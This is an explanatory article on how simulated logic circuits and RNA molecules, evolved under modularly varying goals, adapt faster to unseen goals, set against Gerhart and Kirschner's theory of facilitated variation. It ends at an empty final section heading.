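# Generalization of Evolved Networks to Unseen Goals

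## What does it mean for evolution to generalize?

Natural selection fits a population to the conditions in which it lives. When those conditions change, some populations adapt within a few generations and others take far longer, and their histories may explain part of the difference. Evolution generalizes when a population that has lived through a series of related conditions adapts quickly to a new condition of the same kind, one that none of its ancestors experienced. The word comes from the study of learning, where a student who has practiced addition on a hundred sums generalizes by solving other sums. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, applied it to evolution after simulating populations of logic circuits and RNA molecules. Their work connects earlier simulations of evolving networks to a theory of why animals' bodies so often still work after random mutations.

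### Genomes, phenotypes and fitness

An organism inherits a genotype, the information in its genome. Its phenotype is the anatomy, chemistry, and behavior that develop from that information. In an RNA molecule, the genotype is the sequence of nucleotides and the phenotype is the shape the strand folds into. In a simulated logic circuit, the genotype is a string of bits that encodes the wiring, and the phenotype is the function the circuit computes.

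A mutation is a random change in the genotype. Fitness measures how well the phenotype does under present conditions, by survival and offspring in nature and by a score in a simulation. Selection therefore acts on phenotypes, but offspring inherit genotypes, so the effect of a mutation depends on how the genotype maps to the phenotype. One flipped bit may leave a circuit's function unchanged, change a single output, or change nearly all of them.

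A genetic algorithm applies these ideas in a loop. The program starts with a population of random genomes and gives each one a fitness score that depends only on how well it meets the current goal. It then picks parents at random, with better odds for higher scores, copies their genomes with occasional mutations, and scores the copies in the same way. In the circuit simulations of Parter and colleagues, a genome had 104 bits, the odds of selection rose exponentially with fitness, and each copy carried 0.7 mutations on average. The program also recombined pairs of genomes, though the results generally held without recombination.

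### Two goals that share most of their parts

The circuits consist of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 only when both are 1. XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and EQ outputs 1 when they are equal, so EQ is XOR with every output reversed. OR outputs 1 when at least one input is 1.

| Input a | Input b | a NAND b | a XOR b | a EQ b | a OR b |
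|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

NAND gates alone are enough to build any such function. Four are enough for XOR. The first gate receives a and b, the second receives a and the first gate's output, the third receives b and that same output, and the fourth combines the outputs of the second and third. Feeding the result into both inputs of a fifth gate inverts it and gives EQ. Parter and colleagues chose XOR and EQ because they are the hardest two-input functions to make from NAND gates.

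Now take two goals with four inputs:

G1 = (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

G2 = (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z)

Each goal contains three subgoals, meaning parts that can recur in other goals: a comparison of x with y, a comparison of w with z, and an OR that joins them. Only the comparison of x with y differs between G1 and G2. Four inputs allow 16 combinations, which fall into four groups of four:

| x XOR y | w XOR z | Number of input rows | G1 | G2 |
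|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The goals disagree in exactly 8 of the 16 rows, those where w and z are equal and the output depends only on x and y. In the other rows, w and z differ, so the OR outputs 1 for both goals regardless of x and y.

Fitness in these simulations is the share of truth-table rows that a circuit gets right. A circuit that is perfect for G1 drops from a score of 1 to 0.5 when the goal changes to G2, which is the average score for random guessing. A circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1 would do better, scoring 0.75, because G2 equals 1 in 12 of the 16 rows. The two goals therefore have very different truth tables, even though they are built from similar parts.

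A circuit's wiring determines whether it can benefit from that closeness. A module is a part of a network whose elements interact mostly with each other, and it often serves one subgoal. If one module compares x with y, rewiring it from XOR to EQ turns a G1 circuit into a G2 circuit without changing anything else. G1 also has solutions without such modules, in which the same gates contribute to several subgoals. In those circuits, a change that helps with x and y may disrupt how the circuit handles w and z.

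In fixed-goal evolution, the program keeps one goal, such as G1, throughout. Under modularly varying goals, it switches between goals that always combine the same kinds of subgoals; Parter and colleagues switched every 20 generations. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon found that networks evolving under such goals develop a module for each subgoal, while a constant goal usually produces networks without modules. In a 2007 paper with Parter, *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, they recalled that under a constant goal even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that raise its fitness and blur its modules.

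### Facilitated variation

The biological theory came from John Gerhart and Marc Kirschner, who set it out in a 2005 book, *The Plausibility of Life*. Many biologists had treated selection as the only creative force in evolution, with mutation supplying the raw material. According to *Beyond the Gene*, a paper that discusses the book, Gerhart and Kirschner thought this view left open how small random changes in genes become complex and useful innovations. They proposed that the way an organism is built biases what mutations produce, making random mutations more likely to give useful changes. They called this bias facilitated variation.

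*The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) describes a large set of core components that animals share and that have changed little since the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. These include the machinery for copying DNA, moving cells and passing signals between them. By Gerhart and Kirschner's count, 79 percent of mouse genes retain sequences from before the Cambrian. Most mutations in the working parts of such conserved genes are lethal. They argue that new traits come mainly from changes in regulation, which alter where, when and in what amounts the old components act.

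Gerhart and Kirschner argue that even a body with thousands of components needs few coordinated regulatory changes for each new trait, because of what they call weak regulatory linkage. In a weakly linked process, the response is already complete but inhibits itself, and the signal only removes the inhibition. One of their examples is the development of the vertebrate nervous system, in which a small group of cells in the embryo, the organizer, induces nearby cells to form nerve tissue. The organizer secretes a few substances that block an inhibitory signal among the nearby cells, which then carry out a program they already had, rather than following detailed instructions from the organizer, as biologists long assumed. A signal that carries so little information is easy for evolution to move, replace or strengthen, because its chemistry need not match the response.

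Compartments keep such changes local. Midway through development, an insect embryo has about 100 of these small regions and a vertebrate embryo perhaps 200, each with its own active control genes. Bone-forming cells along the spine make ribs in the chest but not in the neck because different control genes are active in the two places. A regulatory change in one compartment can therefore leave the others unchanged, which limits pleiotropy, the effect of one mutation on several traits.

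The beaks of Darwin's finches illustrate these ideas. Some species have heavy beaks like nutcrackers, and others have thin ones like forceps. Darwin assumed that such differences must build up in very small steps, because the two halves of the beak would no longer meet if the upper one grew much larger and the lower one did not. In the interview *Beyond Darwin*, Kirschner (2013) points out that smaller steps bring smaller advantages, and that small island populations might never accumulate all the mutations required.

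Clifford Tabin's group found a simpler way for beak shape to evolve. They compared a large-beaked and a small-beaked species and found that the large-beaked embryos produced more of a signaling protein, Bmp, in their beak tissue, and produced it earlier. When they added Bmp to the developing beak of a chick, the chick grew a deep, broad beak whose parts fitted each other and the head. Raising the activity of another protein, calmodulin, made the beak longer. The strength of the Bmp signal and the activity of calmodulin therefore control much of the beak's shape. Many different mutations could change the Bmp signal, because they could affect the gene itself, the protein's release, its receptors or its antagonists.

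The chick experiment is good evidence that development coordinates the parts of a beak without help from selection at each step. It is weaker evidence about mutations, since the experimenters supplied the protein directly, and it does not explain how this coordination evolved. Parter and colleagues asked whether a history of changing goals could produce facilitated variation in systems that began without it.

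### More variation, or more useful variation

Evolvability usually means a system's capacity to evolve, but biologists disagree about what it should include. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* (Palmer and Feldman, 2012) contrasts an early definition by Kirschner and Gerhart, the capacity to generate heritable variation in phenotype, with one by Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg that counts only adaptive variants. Reviews still disagree on this point. *Evolvability* (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as the ability to produce and maintain heritable variation, while *The causes of evolvability and their evolution* also requires the variation to be adaptive. By the 2013 interview, Kirschner himself wanted both the amount of variation and its nature to count.

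The amount of variation matters because selection cannot build on variants that never arise or that die. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae regardless of neck length, while the number varies widely among birds. Pélabon and colleagues cite a proposed explanation that, in mammals, changes to these vertebrae cause harmful side effects elsewhere in the body.

How well a logic circuit generalizes depends on which functions its mutations produce, not only on how many. Suppose that circuits A and B both compute G1 perfectly. Single mutations of A yield forty different functions, none of them near G2. Single mutations of B yield only six, but one is G2. B is therefore the better starting point if G2 is the next goal, though A may be better for some other goal.

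The usefulness of heritable variation depends on future conditions, so it can't be measured until someone specifies them. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness and evolvability, uses a common substitute, which is to count the distinct heritable phenotypes within reach, whether or not they are useful. Jeremy Draghi and Wagner avoided this substitute in a model with only 16 possible targets by measuring how much closer populations came, on average, to all of them within 25 generations. Parter and colleagues defined evolvability as the capacity to produce heritable variation that is useful for adaptation, and they judged usefulness against future goals that resemble past ones in structure.

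Palmer and Feldman object that no such measure predicts which lineages will last. A lineage that readily produces helpful variants may still die out first, because it also produces harmful ones or because it lacks the right ones at the start. They would measure the probability that a lineage survives for a given number of generations. Their objection matters for claims about long-term success in nature, but less for claims about how fast a surviving population reaches a new goal.

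### The problem of foresight

Circuits A and B have the same fitness under G1. The genetic algorithm selects only on that fitness, so it cannot favor B for being one mutation away from achieving G2. The same holds for animals. A finch does not have more offspring today just because its descendants could easily evolve larger beaks. Why, then, would selection on present fitness produce organisms that are ready for later goals?

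*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to expect a lineage that has reached its goal to become more uniform and harder to change. Where selection can influence how much offspring vary, it nearly always reduces the variation, because most departures from a successful phenotype are worse than the original. Kirschner remarks that any suggestion of selection for a characteristic with no immediate use can make a lot of biologists angry. Gerhart and Kirschner deny that their theory needs such selection, and regard facilitated variation as a by-product of traits that were useful at the time.

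### Memory and generalization

The problem is much milder for goals that recur. If the goal alternates between G1 and G2, genomes that can switch solutions with one mutation leave more descendants after each change of goal, and the population may come to stay genetically close to both solutions. This fast return to past goals is memory, whereas generalization is fast adaptation to goals that were never selected for, so no ancestor benefited from being close to them.

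Kouvaris and colleagues illustrate the difference with a family of eight target phenotypes, drawn as insects with or without parts such as wings and antennae. Their simulated populations evolve toward only three of the eight. A population that can produce only those three has memorized its past targets, while one that also produces some of the other five has learned the rule by which the family combines its parts.

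For the circuits, Parter and colleagues define the corresponding family by the way a goal splits into parts. One function, g, combines x with y; a second, h, combines w with z; and a third, f, combines the two results:

f(g(x, y), h(w, z))

This family is the goal language, the set of all goals that share the decomposition of the past goals. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs, or 0.8 percent, have this form. For a population that has encountered G1, G2 and a third goal, (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z), future goals divide as follows.

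| Next goal | Relation to the past | Ability at work if adaptation is fast |
|---|---|---|
| (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z) | Met before, as G2 | Memory |
| (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) | New-combination goal: familiar subgoals in a new arrangement | Generalization |
| (x AND y) OR (w XOR z) | Novel-module goal: one subgoal never met before | Generalization |
| A truth table drawn at random | Almost always outside the goal language | Readiness for change of any kind |

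Reaching an unseen goal quickly is not enough to show that a population generalizes. The goal may be easy, so a fair test compares the population with others evolved under a fixed goal. The population might also evolve quickly toward any goal, perhaps because it mutates more, in which case it should be quick on random truth tables too.

The two kinds of unseen goal also differ in difficulty. The new-combination goal in the table needs EQ on both pairs of inputs, and the population has already encountered EQ on each pair separately. Flipping two remembered switches at once would solve it. There is no such switch for x AND y, which no ancestor was selected to compute.

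## Did evolved circuits and RNA adapt faster to goals they had never met?

Parter and colleagues found that circuits evolved under modularly varying goals adapted faster than fixed-goal circuits to both new combinations and novel modules. RNA molecules evolved under varying goals had an advantage only on new combinations. On random truth tables, the two groups of circuits did about equally well, so the varying goals had prepared circuits for goals of a particular form rather than making them faster to adapt in general.

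### The circuit experiment

Each circuit had four inputs, one output and at most 12 NAND gates, and a 104-bit genome encoded its wiring. A gate could feed its output back to itself or to an earlier gate, forming a loop. Each population held 5,000 circuits and evolved for 100,000 generations, so the program scored 500 million circuits in each run.

The fixed-goal runs always used G1, (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z). The main varying-goal runs switched at random among G1, G2 and G3. G2 replaces the first XOR in G1 with EQ, and G3 replaces the second.

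The goal switched every 20 generations, so a run contained about 5,000 periods. Each switch changed only one module from XOR to EQ or back, so a population evolving toward G2 had to evolve toward G1 again before it faced G3.

Parter and colleagues report that goal-switching rates across several orders of magnitude produced adaptable circuits. They expect the effect to disappear at both extremes, because very rare switches amount to a series of fixed goals, and genomes have no time to take up information about each goal when switches are very frequent. They also varied the goals, for instance by switching the joining function between OR and AND, and reached similar conclusions for all six Boolean goals they studied.

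### The RNA experiment

An RNA strand is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. Matching stretches of the strand can pair with each other, folding it into a hairpin, a paired stem that ends in an unpaired loop. The main RNA goal was the cloverleaf shape of a yeast transfer RNA, a molecule that carries an amino acid to where the cell builds proteins. The cloverleaf's three arms serve as its modules. Two are plain hairpins, and the third is a hairpin with a bulge.

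The genomes were sequences of 76 nucleotides, in populations of 500 that evolved for 100,000 generations without recombination. A standard folding program predicted the most stable shape of each sequence. Fitness then depended on how far this shape was from the goal:

fitness = 1 − d/B

Here B is the length of the sequence and d is the number of edits needed to turn the molecule's shape into the goal. A molecule that folds exactly into the goal scores 1, and a 76-nucleotide molecule that is 19 edits away scores 0.75.

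Three further goals each replaced one arm of the cloverleaf with an open loop, a stretch that stays unpaired. As with the circuits, the goal could switch every 20 generations, changing one module at a time. Since each of the three arms can be folded or open, eight shapes are possible. The varying-goal populations were exposed to four of them, the full cloverleaf and the three shapes with one open arm. The other four shapes have two or three open arms, and their number matches the number of new-combination goals that Parter and colleagues tested in RNA. They repeated the main comparisons with five other RNA structures and found similar results.

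### Counting the goal language

A short count gives the 520 functions in the circuits' goal language, those of the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)).

A function of two inputs has four rows in its truth table, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Two of them are constant, always 0 or always 1. The other 14 form seven pairs of opposites, such as XOR with EQ and AND with NAND. Replacing g by its opposite makes no difference to the whole if f reverses that input, so there are only seven distinct choices for g, and likewise seven for h. The joining function f must respond to both of its inputs. Of the 16 candidates, two are constant and four depend on one input alone, which leaves ten. The number of functions that use both halves is therefore

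7 × 7 × 10 = 490

Another 30 functions fit the form but depend on at most one pair of inputs: 14 depend only on x and y, 14 only on w and z, and two are constant. This brings the total to 520.

An older result from circuit theory confirms the total. Butler (1975), in *On the Number of Functions Realized by Cascades and Disjunctive Networks*, cites a formula by Maruoka and Honda for networks in which two-input cells form a fixed tree. With k inputs, such a network can compute (2·6ᵏ + 8)/5 functions, or 520 when k is 4. A second formula, (2/5)·5ᵏ, gives the number of functions that depend on every input, or 250 when k is 4. The other 240 of the 490 use inputs from both halves but ignore at least one input, as x OR (w XOR z) does.

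The goals used during evolution came from a far smaller set. Each goal applies XOR or EQ to each of two pairs of inputs and joins the results with AND or OR, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 goals, all with different truth tables. Each run used two or three of them.

One simple circuit layout shows how closely these eight goals are related. An XOR takes four NAND gates. The formula for OR in *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), which restates the circuit experiment in a formal framework, is

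a OR b = (a NAND a) NAND (b NAND b)

The OR takes three gates, two that invert the inputs and one that joins them. Two XOR modules followed by this OR compute G1 with 11 gates. If a wire bypasses the inverter on the x and y side, the joining gate receives the opposite signal from that module, and the circuit computes G2 instead. Bypassing the other inverter gives G3, and bypassing both gives (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z). Adding an inverter at the output of any of these circuits makes it compute an AND goal.

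| Goal | NAND gates in this layout | Rows that differ from G1 | Status after a history of G1, G2 and G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x XOR y) OR (w XOR z) | 11 | 0 | Met, as G1 |
| (x EQ y) OR (w XOR z) | 10 | 8 | Met, as G2 |
| (x XOR y) OR (w EQ z) | 10 | 8 | Met, as G3 |
| (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) | 9 | 8 | Unseen, new combination |
| (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z) | 10 | 8 | Unseen, AND is a novel module |
| (x EQ y) AND (w XOR z) | 11 | 8 | Unseen, AND is a novel module |
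| (x XOR y) AND (w EQ z) | 11 | 8 | Unseen, AND is a novel module |
| (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z) | 12 | 16 | Unseen, AND is a novel module |

This layout shows that 12 gates are enough to compute any of the eight goals with separate modules, though evolved circuits need not follow it. The table also shows that differences between truth tables cannot explain why one of these goals would be easier for a population than another. A perfect G1 circuit scores 0.5 on G2 and G3, which the varying-goal populations faced repeatedly, and it also scores 0.5 on four of the five unseen goals.

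For circuits that have already evolved toward G1, G2 and G3, the only new-combination goal in this set is (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z). In the layout above, it is the simplest of the eight to build, so a quick solution alone would be weak evidence of generalization.

### Returning to goals met before

Parter and colleagues began each comparison with two kinds of populations, both adapted to G1. The fixed-goal populations had evolved only toward G1, and the varying-goal populations came from the end of their last period under G1. The program then changed the goal and recorded the best fitness in each population in every generation.

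They rescaled these scores so that 1 is a perfect solution and 0 is the best score expected in a random population of the same size. Without this correction, the scores would look better than they are, because a random population of 5,000 is likely to contain a circuit that scores at least 0.75 on an OR goal.

When the new goal was G2 or G3, the varying-goal circuits often solved it within a single generation, usually with one or two mutations. Fixed-goal populations needed about a dozen times more generations and about five times more mutations. The varying-goal populations acquired this ability within their first few thousand generations.

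A single generation can be enough because the population produces so many mutations. With 5,000 copies and 0.7 mutations per copy, each generation has about 3,500 mutations spread over 104 positions, so every one-bit change arises about 34 times. If one bit separates a G1 circuit from a G2 circuit, the population almost certainly contains a G2 circuit when the goal changes, and selection only has to spread it.

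This comparison measures memory, since the varying-goal populations had met G2 and G3 before.

### New combinations

The varying-goal populations again adapted faster to new-combination goals, in both circuits and RNA. Parter and colleagues also tested the two kinds of genome in direct competition. They filled half of a starting population with fixed-goal genomes and half with varying-goal genomes, set a new-combination goal, and observed whose descendants took over. Descendants of the varying-goal genomes took over in about 75 percent of the circuit runs and 68 percent of the RNA runs.

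A circuit's fitness depends only on what it computes, so two circuits that solve G1 perfectly start with the same fitness under any new goal, whatever their histories. The same is true of two RNA molecules that fold into the same shape. Which one adapts faster therefore depends mostly on whose mutants improve first.

The RNA result comes from 120 runs, 30 for each of four goals. If the sides were evenly matched and the runs independent, each side would be expected to win half the runs, and its share would fall between about 41 and 59 percent in 19 out of 20 such experiments. The observed share of 68 percent is well above that range, although the fixed-goal side still won nearly a third of the runs.

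The share of wins does not show how large the lead was, because selection in these simulations favors high scores so strongly that a side with a small head start can take over the whole population. The recorded fitness curves are better evidence about speed, and they support the same conclusion.

A population that still carries the modules for earlier goals may need only two mutations to combine them in a new way. Suppose that one bit switches the x and y module between XOR and EQ, and another bit does the same for w and z. Moving from G1 to (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) then requires flipping both bits. Flipping only one produces G2 or G3, which brings no gain because each agrees with the new goal in 8 of 16 rows, the same number as G1. At the mutation rate used, a copy with both changes should appear about once every four or five generations in a population of 5,000 nearly identical genomes. Copies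 with one flipped bit can also survive, since they score no worse than the rest, and acquire the other change later.

RNA has an easier path. If the goal has two open arms, a cloverleaf that opens one of them is closer to the goal and therefore fitter, so selection can favor each familiar change separately.

Success on new combinations, though it counts as generalization, may require little more than a separate memory for each module.

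### Novel modules

Novel-module goals are a stronger test. Parter and colleagues took the familiar circuit goal and replaced one of its two XORs, or its OR, with a two-input function the population had never encountered, such as AND or NOR. They tested 20 such goals, with 30 simulations in each scenario. The varying-goal circuits adapted significantly faster than the fixed-goal circuits, and their descendants won about 70 percent of the competitions.

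These goals vary in difficulty. XOR and EQ take many NAND gates to build, so replacing one of them often simplifies the circuit. For example, (x AND y) OR (w XOR z) needs only 7 gates in a layout like the one above, compared with 11 for G1. It also differs from G1 in only 6 rows, while G2 differs in 8. Replacing the OR in G1 with XOR gives a harder function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of the four inputs are 1. Three XOR modules of four gates each would compute it, using all 12 gates.

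The advantage of the varying-goal circuits grew with the difficulty of the goal, which Parter and colleagues measured by how many generations a population needed to solve it from scratch. This is probably because any population solves an easy goal quickly, so a better starting point saves little time. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) had reported a similar pattern in populations that start from random genomes. These populations reach a goal in fewer generations when goals vary modularly, with the largest gains on the hardest problems.

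In RNA, the two histories made no significant difference on novel-module goals.

| Next goal | Speed of adaptation | Competitions won by the varying-goal side |
|---|---|---|
| Met before | Fixed-goal populations took about 12 times more generations and 5 times more mutations | Not applicable |
| New combination | Varying-goal populations faster in circuits and RNA | Circuits about 75%, RNA about 68% |
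| Novel module | Varying-goal populations faster in circuits, no significant difference in RNA | Circuits about 70% |
| Random truth table (circuits) | No significant difference | About 50% |

### The comparison with random goals

The last row of the table counts against the simpler explanations that varying-goal circuits could change quickly in any direction, or that fixed-goal circuits had become so settled after 100,000 generations under G1 that any other circuits would adapt faster. Either would have given the varying-goal circuits an advantage on random truth tables too, but Parter and colleagues found none across 35 such goals. In some tests with randomly picked goals, the varying-goal populations were even slower.

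They chose random goals about as difficult as the novel-module goals. This matters because the advantage depends on difficulty. With easier random goals, the two sides might have tied only because both finished quickly.

The competitions showed no significant difference in speed, but a small general advantage could have gone undetected. It would have to be much smaller than the advantage on modular goals, because the win rate was about 50 percent.

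### Did the circuits learn the whole goal language?

Parter and colleagues conclude that the populations learned the language of their past environments. But they defined that language themselves, and the three past goals fit many other definitions. The outputs of G1, G2 and G3 also depend only on whether x equals y and whether w equals z, a much narrower regularity that only 16 functions share. A population that had learned only this narrower rule would be prepared for (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z), but there would be no reason to expect it to do well on (x AND y) OR (w XOR z), where it matters whether x and y are both 0 or both 1.

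The novel-module results therefore favor the broader definition. Parter and colleagues also explain that some definition is needed because no history could prepare a population for a goal picked at random, which has no connection with the past. Their boundary does separate goals on which the varying-goal circuits had an advantage from those on which they had none.

The tests cover only some of the goals inside that boundary, though. A novel-module goal changes one subgoal and keeps the other two. Besides G1, the language contains 249 functions that depend on all four inputs, and replacing one of G1's subgoals can produce 25 of them, about a tenth. A goal such as (x AND y) XOR (w NOR z) is also in the language, but all three of its subgoals are new. An advantage on goals that differ from G1 by one subgoal makes an advantage on the rest plausible, but does not establish it.

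The random goals also don't show how specific the learning was. A population might have learned to keep x with y and w with z, or it might have acquired a more general tendency to solve problems in separate parts. The goal (x XOR w) OR (y XOR z) would help to tell these apart, because it has the same kinds of modules as G1 but pairs the inputs differently, which puts it outside the language as defined. Random truth tables seldom help, because few of them split into two pairs of inputs. Butler counts 1,208 four-input functions that do so under at least one way of pairing the inputs, less than 2 percent of the total.

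Even the distinction between the two classes of unseen goal depends on notation. The function (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) has the same truth table as (x XOR y) NAND (w XOR z). The first form combines familiar subgoals, while the second keeps both XORs and introduces a new joining function. Both forms are in the language, so the ambiguity does not affect the main result, but it is a reason not to read much into the gap between 75 and 70 percent.

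### Failed runs and the weaker RNA result

The main statistics include only simulations that reached a perfect score within 100,000 generations, which could bias the comparison. If varying goals caused many populations to fail, those that succeeded might be unusually adaptable, and the average over all populations would be worse. Parter and colleagues report that they reached similar conclusions when they analyzed every run.

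They attribute the weaker RNA result to a difference in the goals. Any molecule that folds into the cloverleaf is modular, with three separate arms, whether it evolved under fixed or varying goals. But circuits that compute G1 rarely have separate modules unless the goals vary. Evolving under varying goals therefore adds more to a circuit than to an RNA molecule.

This explanation fits the results, but Parter and colleagues offered it after seeing them, and the experiments differed in other ways. The RNA populations did not recombine and were smaller, at 500 rather than the 5,000 used for circuits. Recombination is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, since the circuit results generally held without it. Population size is harder to rule out, because they chose these sizes as the smallest at which many of their effects appeared.

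The RNA results would also be expected if each arm had a memory of only its own past states. Such a molecule could open two familiar arms at once, but would have no advantage in reaching a shape that none of its arms had taken before. The argument for generalization beyond familiar parts therefore depends on the circuit results.

### Switching without shared subgoals

When Parter and colleagues switched between randomly chosen goals, populations usually failed to find a solution that could adapt quickly to both. Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, describe the same outcome, "evolutionary confusion", in a mathematical model by Kashtan and others. Each individual in that model is a matrix that turns inputs into outputs, and larger errors and larger entries lower its fitness. Modularly varying goals led to modular matrices and fast adaptation,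 while randomly changing goals generally did not.

Alternating between goals did not always help populations adapt to new ones. Some pairs of goals share no modular structure but happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between two such goals evolved genomes close to both solutions and adapted rapidly at every switch. Their phenotypes were not modular, and they generally adapted very poorly to new goals. A changing environment can therefore produce memory of past goals without generalization, so fast adaptation to past goals is no evidence that a population will adapt well to unseen ones.

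It is harder to tell how much the lack of modular structure contributed to the poor performance on new goals. Parter and colleagues acknowledge that two unrelated goals define no language, so there is no natural set of unseen goals on which to test these populations. Populations with a modular history had no advantage on arbitrary goals either. The most informative test would be to give both kinds of population the same unseen modular goals, such as (x AND y) OR (w XOR z), and measure which adapts faster.

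## What in the evolved genomes makes useful novelty likely?

Every population in these experiments mutated at the same rate, so the populations that evolved under varying goals must have adapted faster because of how their mutations affected the phenotype. Parter and colleagues measured several features of the evolved genomes that could account for the difference. Some of these features explain only memory, and the evidence that others explain generalization comes from the circuits alone.

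### Phenotypes one mutation away

The phenotypic neighborhood of a genome is the set of phenotypes that a single point mutation can produce from it. A circuit genome of 104 bits has 104 neighboring genomes, one for each bit that can flip. An RNA sequence of 76 nucleotides has 228, because each nucleotide can change into three others.

Parter and colleagues took genomes adapted to the current goal and recorded the best score for a past goal among each genome's neighbors. To see how genomes without any history would score, they used optimization programs to generate genomes with the same phenotype. The neighborhoods of varying-goal genomes contained phenotypes with high fitness for past goals, while those of fixed-goal genomes scored significantly lower on the same goals.

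### The center and the edge of a neutral network

Many different genomes produce the same phenotype. Connecting those that differ by one mutation gives a neutral network, and a lineage can move through it without changing its phenotype or fitness. Most mutations near the center of the network preserve the phenotype, while many at the edge change it.

A constant goal moves a population toward the center, even though every genome on the network has the same fitness. As van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen explain in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), genomes differ in how many of their copies keep the phenotype. A genome with L positions and A possible letters at each has L(A − 1) neighbors. If d of these share its phenotype, and each copy carries one mutation with probability μ, the share of copies that keep the phenotype is

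1 − μ(1 − d / (L(A − 1)))

They tested their theory on RNA sequences of 18 nucleotides, which have 54 neighbors each. One network contained 51,028 sequences that fold into the same shape and have between 1 and 24 neutral neighbors, with an average of 12. If 70 percent of copies carry a mutation, a sequence with 24 neutral neighbors passes its shape on to 61 percent of its copies, while a sequence with 12 passes it on to 46 percent. Sequences with more neutral neighbors therefore leave more working descendants. Simulated populations settled at an average of about 15.7 neutral neighbors, as the theory predicted, wherever on the network they started.

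This effect requires a steady supply of mutations and disappears in very small populations. Parter and colleagues' RNA populations were their smaller ones, but they still produced about 350 mutations per generation, which was probably enough.

Alternating goals can instead favor genotypes that are one mutation away from meeting the other goal. In *Evolution of Genetic Potential*, Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann (2005) modeled a gene with five variants arranged in a ring, each of which can mutate into either of its neighbors. The first three variants give phenotype A, the fourth gives an intermediate phenotype, and the fifth, which is next to the first, gives phenotype B. When conditions always favored A, the middle A variant was the most common, at 41 percent, compared with 29 percent for each of the other two. When conditions alternated between favoring A and favoring B at a moderate rate, most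 of the population had either the B variant or the A variant next to it.

When conditions changed more slowly, the population had time to reach the robust middle of A during each period. When they changed very fast, the intermediate phenotype took over because it did reasonably well in both conditions.

Meyers and colleagues found that a population can lie near such a border not only because it is on its way from one phenotype to the other. They used a larger model based on the genetic code, in which conditions alternately favored water-repelling and water-attracting amino acids. Under continual alternation, mutations were always more likely to change the favored phenotype than at any time after a single change of conditions. At a mutation rate of one in 100,000, this held for periods of alternation from about ten generations to a million.

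The results for circuits and RNA molecules are consistent with this. Fixed-goal genomes were more robust to mutation and had less varied neighborhoods. Varying-goal genomes seemed to lie at the edge of their neutral network, on the side closest to the networks for past goals.

### Genetic triggers

A few positions in the genome account for much of this closeness. Parter and colleagues call these positions genetic triggers. One mutation at a trigger switches a module between prepared states. They found the triggers by measuring how much the content of each position in the genome depended on the current goal.

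The measurement uses entropy, H, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A position that contains 0 half the time and 1 half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a position that never changes has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a position X and the goal T is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains when the goal is known. Suppose that two goals are equally frequent. If a position contains 0 under one goal and 1 under the other in 90 percent of cases, the remaining uncertainty is

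H(X|T) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the position carries about 0.53 bits of information about the goal.

| Content of the position | H(X) | H(X given T) | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches the goal 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Varies at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A position that never changes carries no information by this measure, even if every module depends on it. The method therefore finds switches but not the parts of the genome needed for every goal.

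In one evolved circuit, 2 of the 104 genome positions acted as switches. Position 31 switched the x and y module, which G2 changes, and position 28 switched the w and z module, which G3 changes. Information about the goal became concentrated in a few such positions as evolution went on.

In RNA, more positions carried some information about the goal, but the triggers were still easy to identify. They usually lay in the stem of the hairpin they controlled, where changing one nucleotide could turn a folded arm into an open loop or vice versa.

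One nucleotide can have such a large effect because the molecule is close to a balance between two shapes. Heat makes an RNA strand fluctuate among shapes, and the strand spends most of its time in the most stable ones. Parter and colleagues examined all shapes within 5kT of the most stable one, where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. A shape at the limit of this range occurs about 1/150 as often as the most stable shape. For varying-goal molecules, the range included shapes with high fitness for past goals, while the shapes available to fixed-goal molecules were significantly less fit for new goals. A trigger mutation can therefore stabilize a shape that the molecule already sometimes takes.

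Gerhart and Kirschner describe a similar arrangement in allosteric proteins, which switch spontaneously between an active and an inactive form and strongly favor the inactive one. A molecule that binds better to the active form stabilizes it, which turns the protein on but doesn't determine what the protein does. Parter and colleagues regard triggers as a simple example of the same weak regulatory linkage, although in their simulations a mutation takes the place of the signaling molecule.

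This kind of sensitivity can evolve without modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated hosts and parasites whose phenotypes come from networks of genes that raise or lower each other's activity. Sensitivity to mutation gave these networks new phenotypes as their targets alternated, but the paper reports no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. This agrees with Parter and colleagues' results for pairs of unrelated goals, where populations adapted rapidly at every switch but did poorly on new goals.

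### Effects within and between modules

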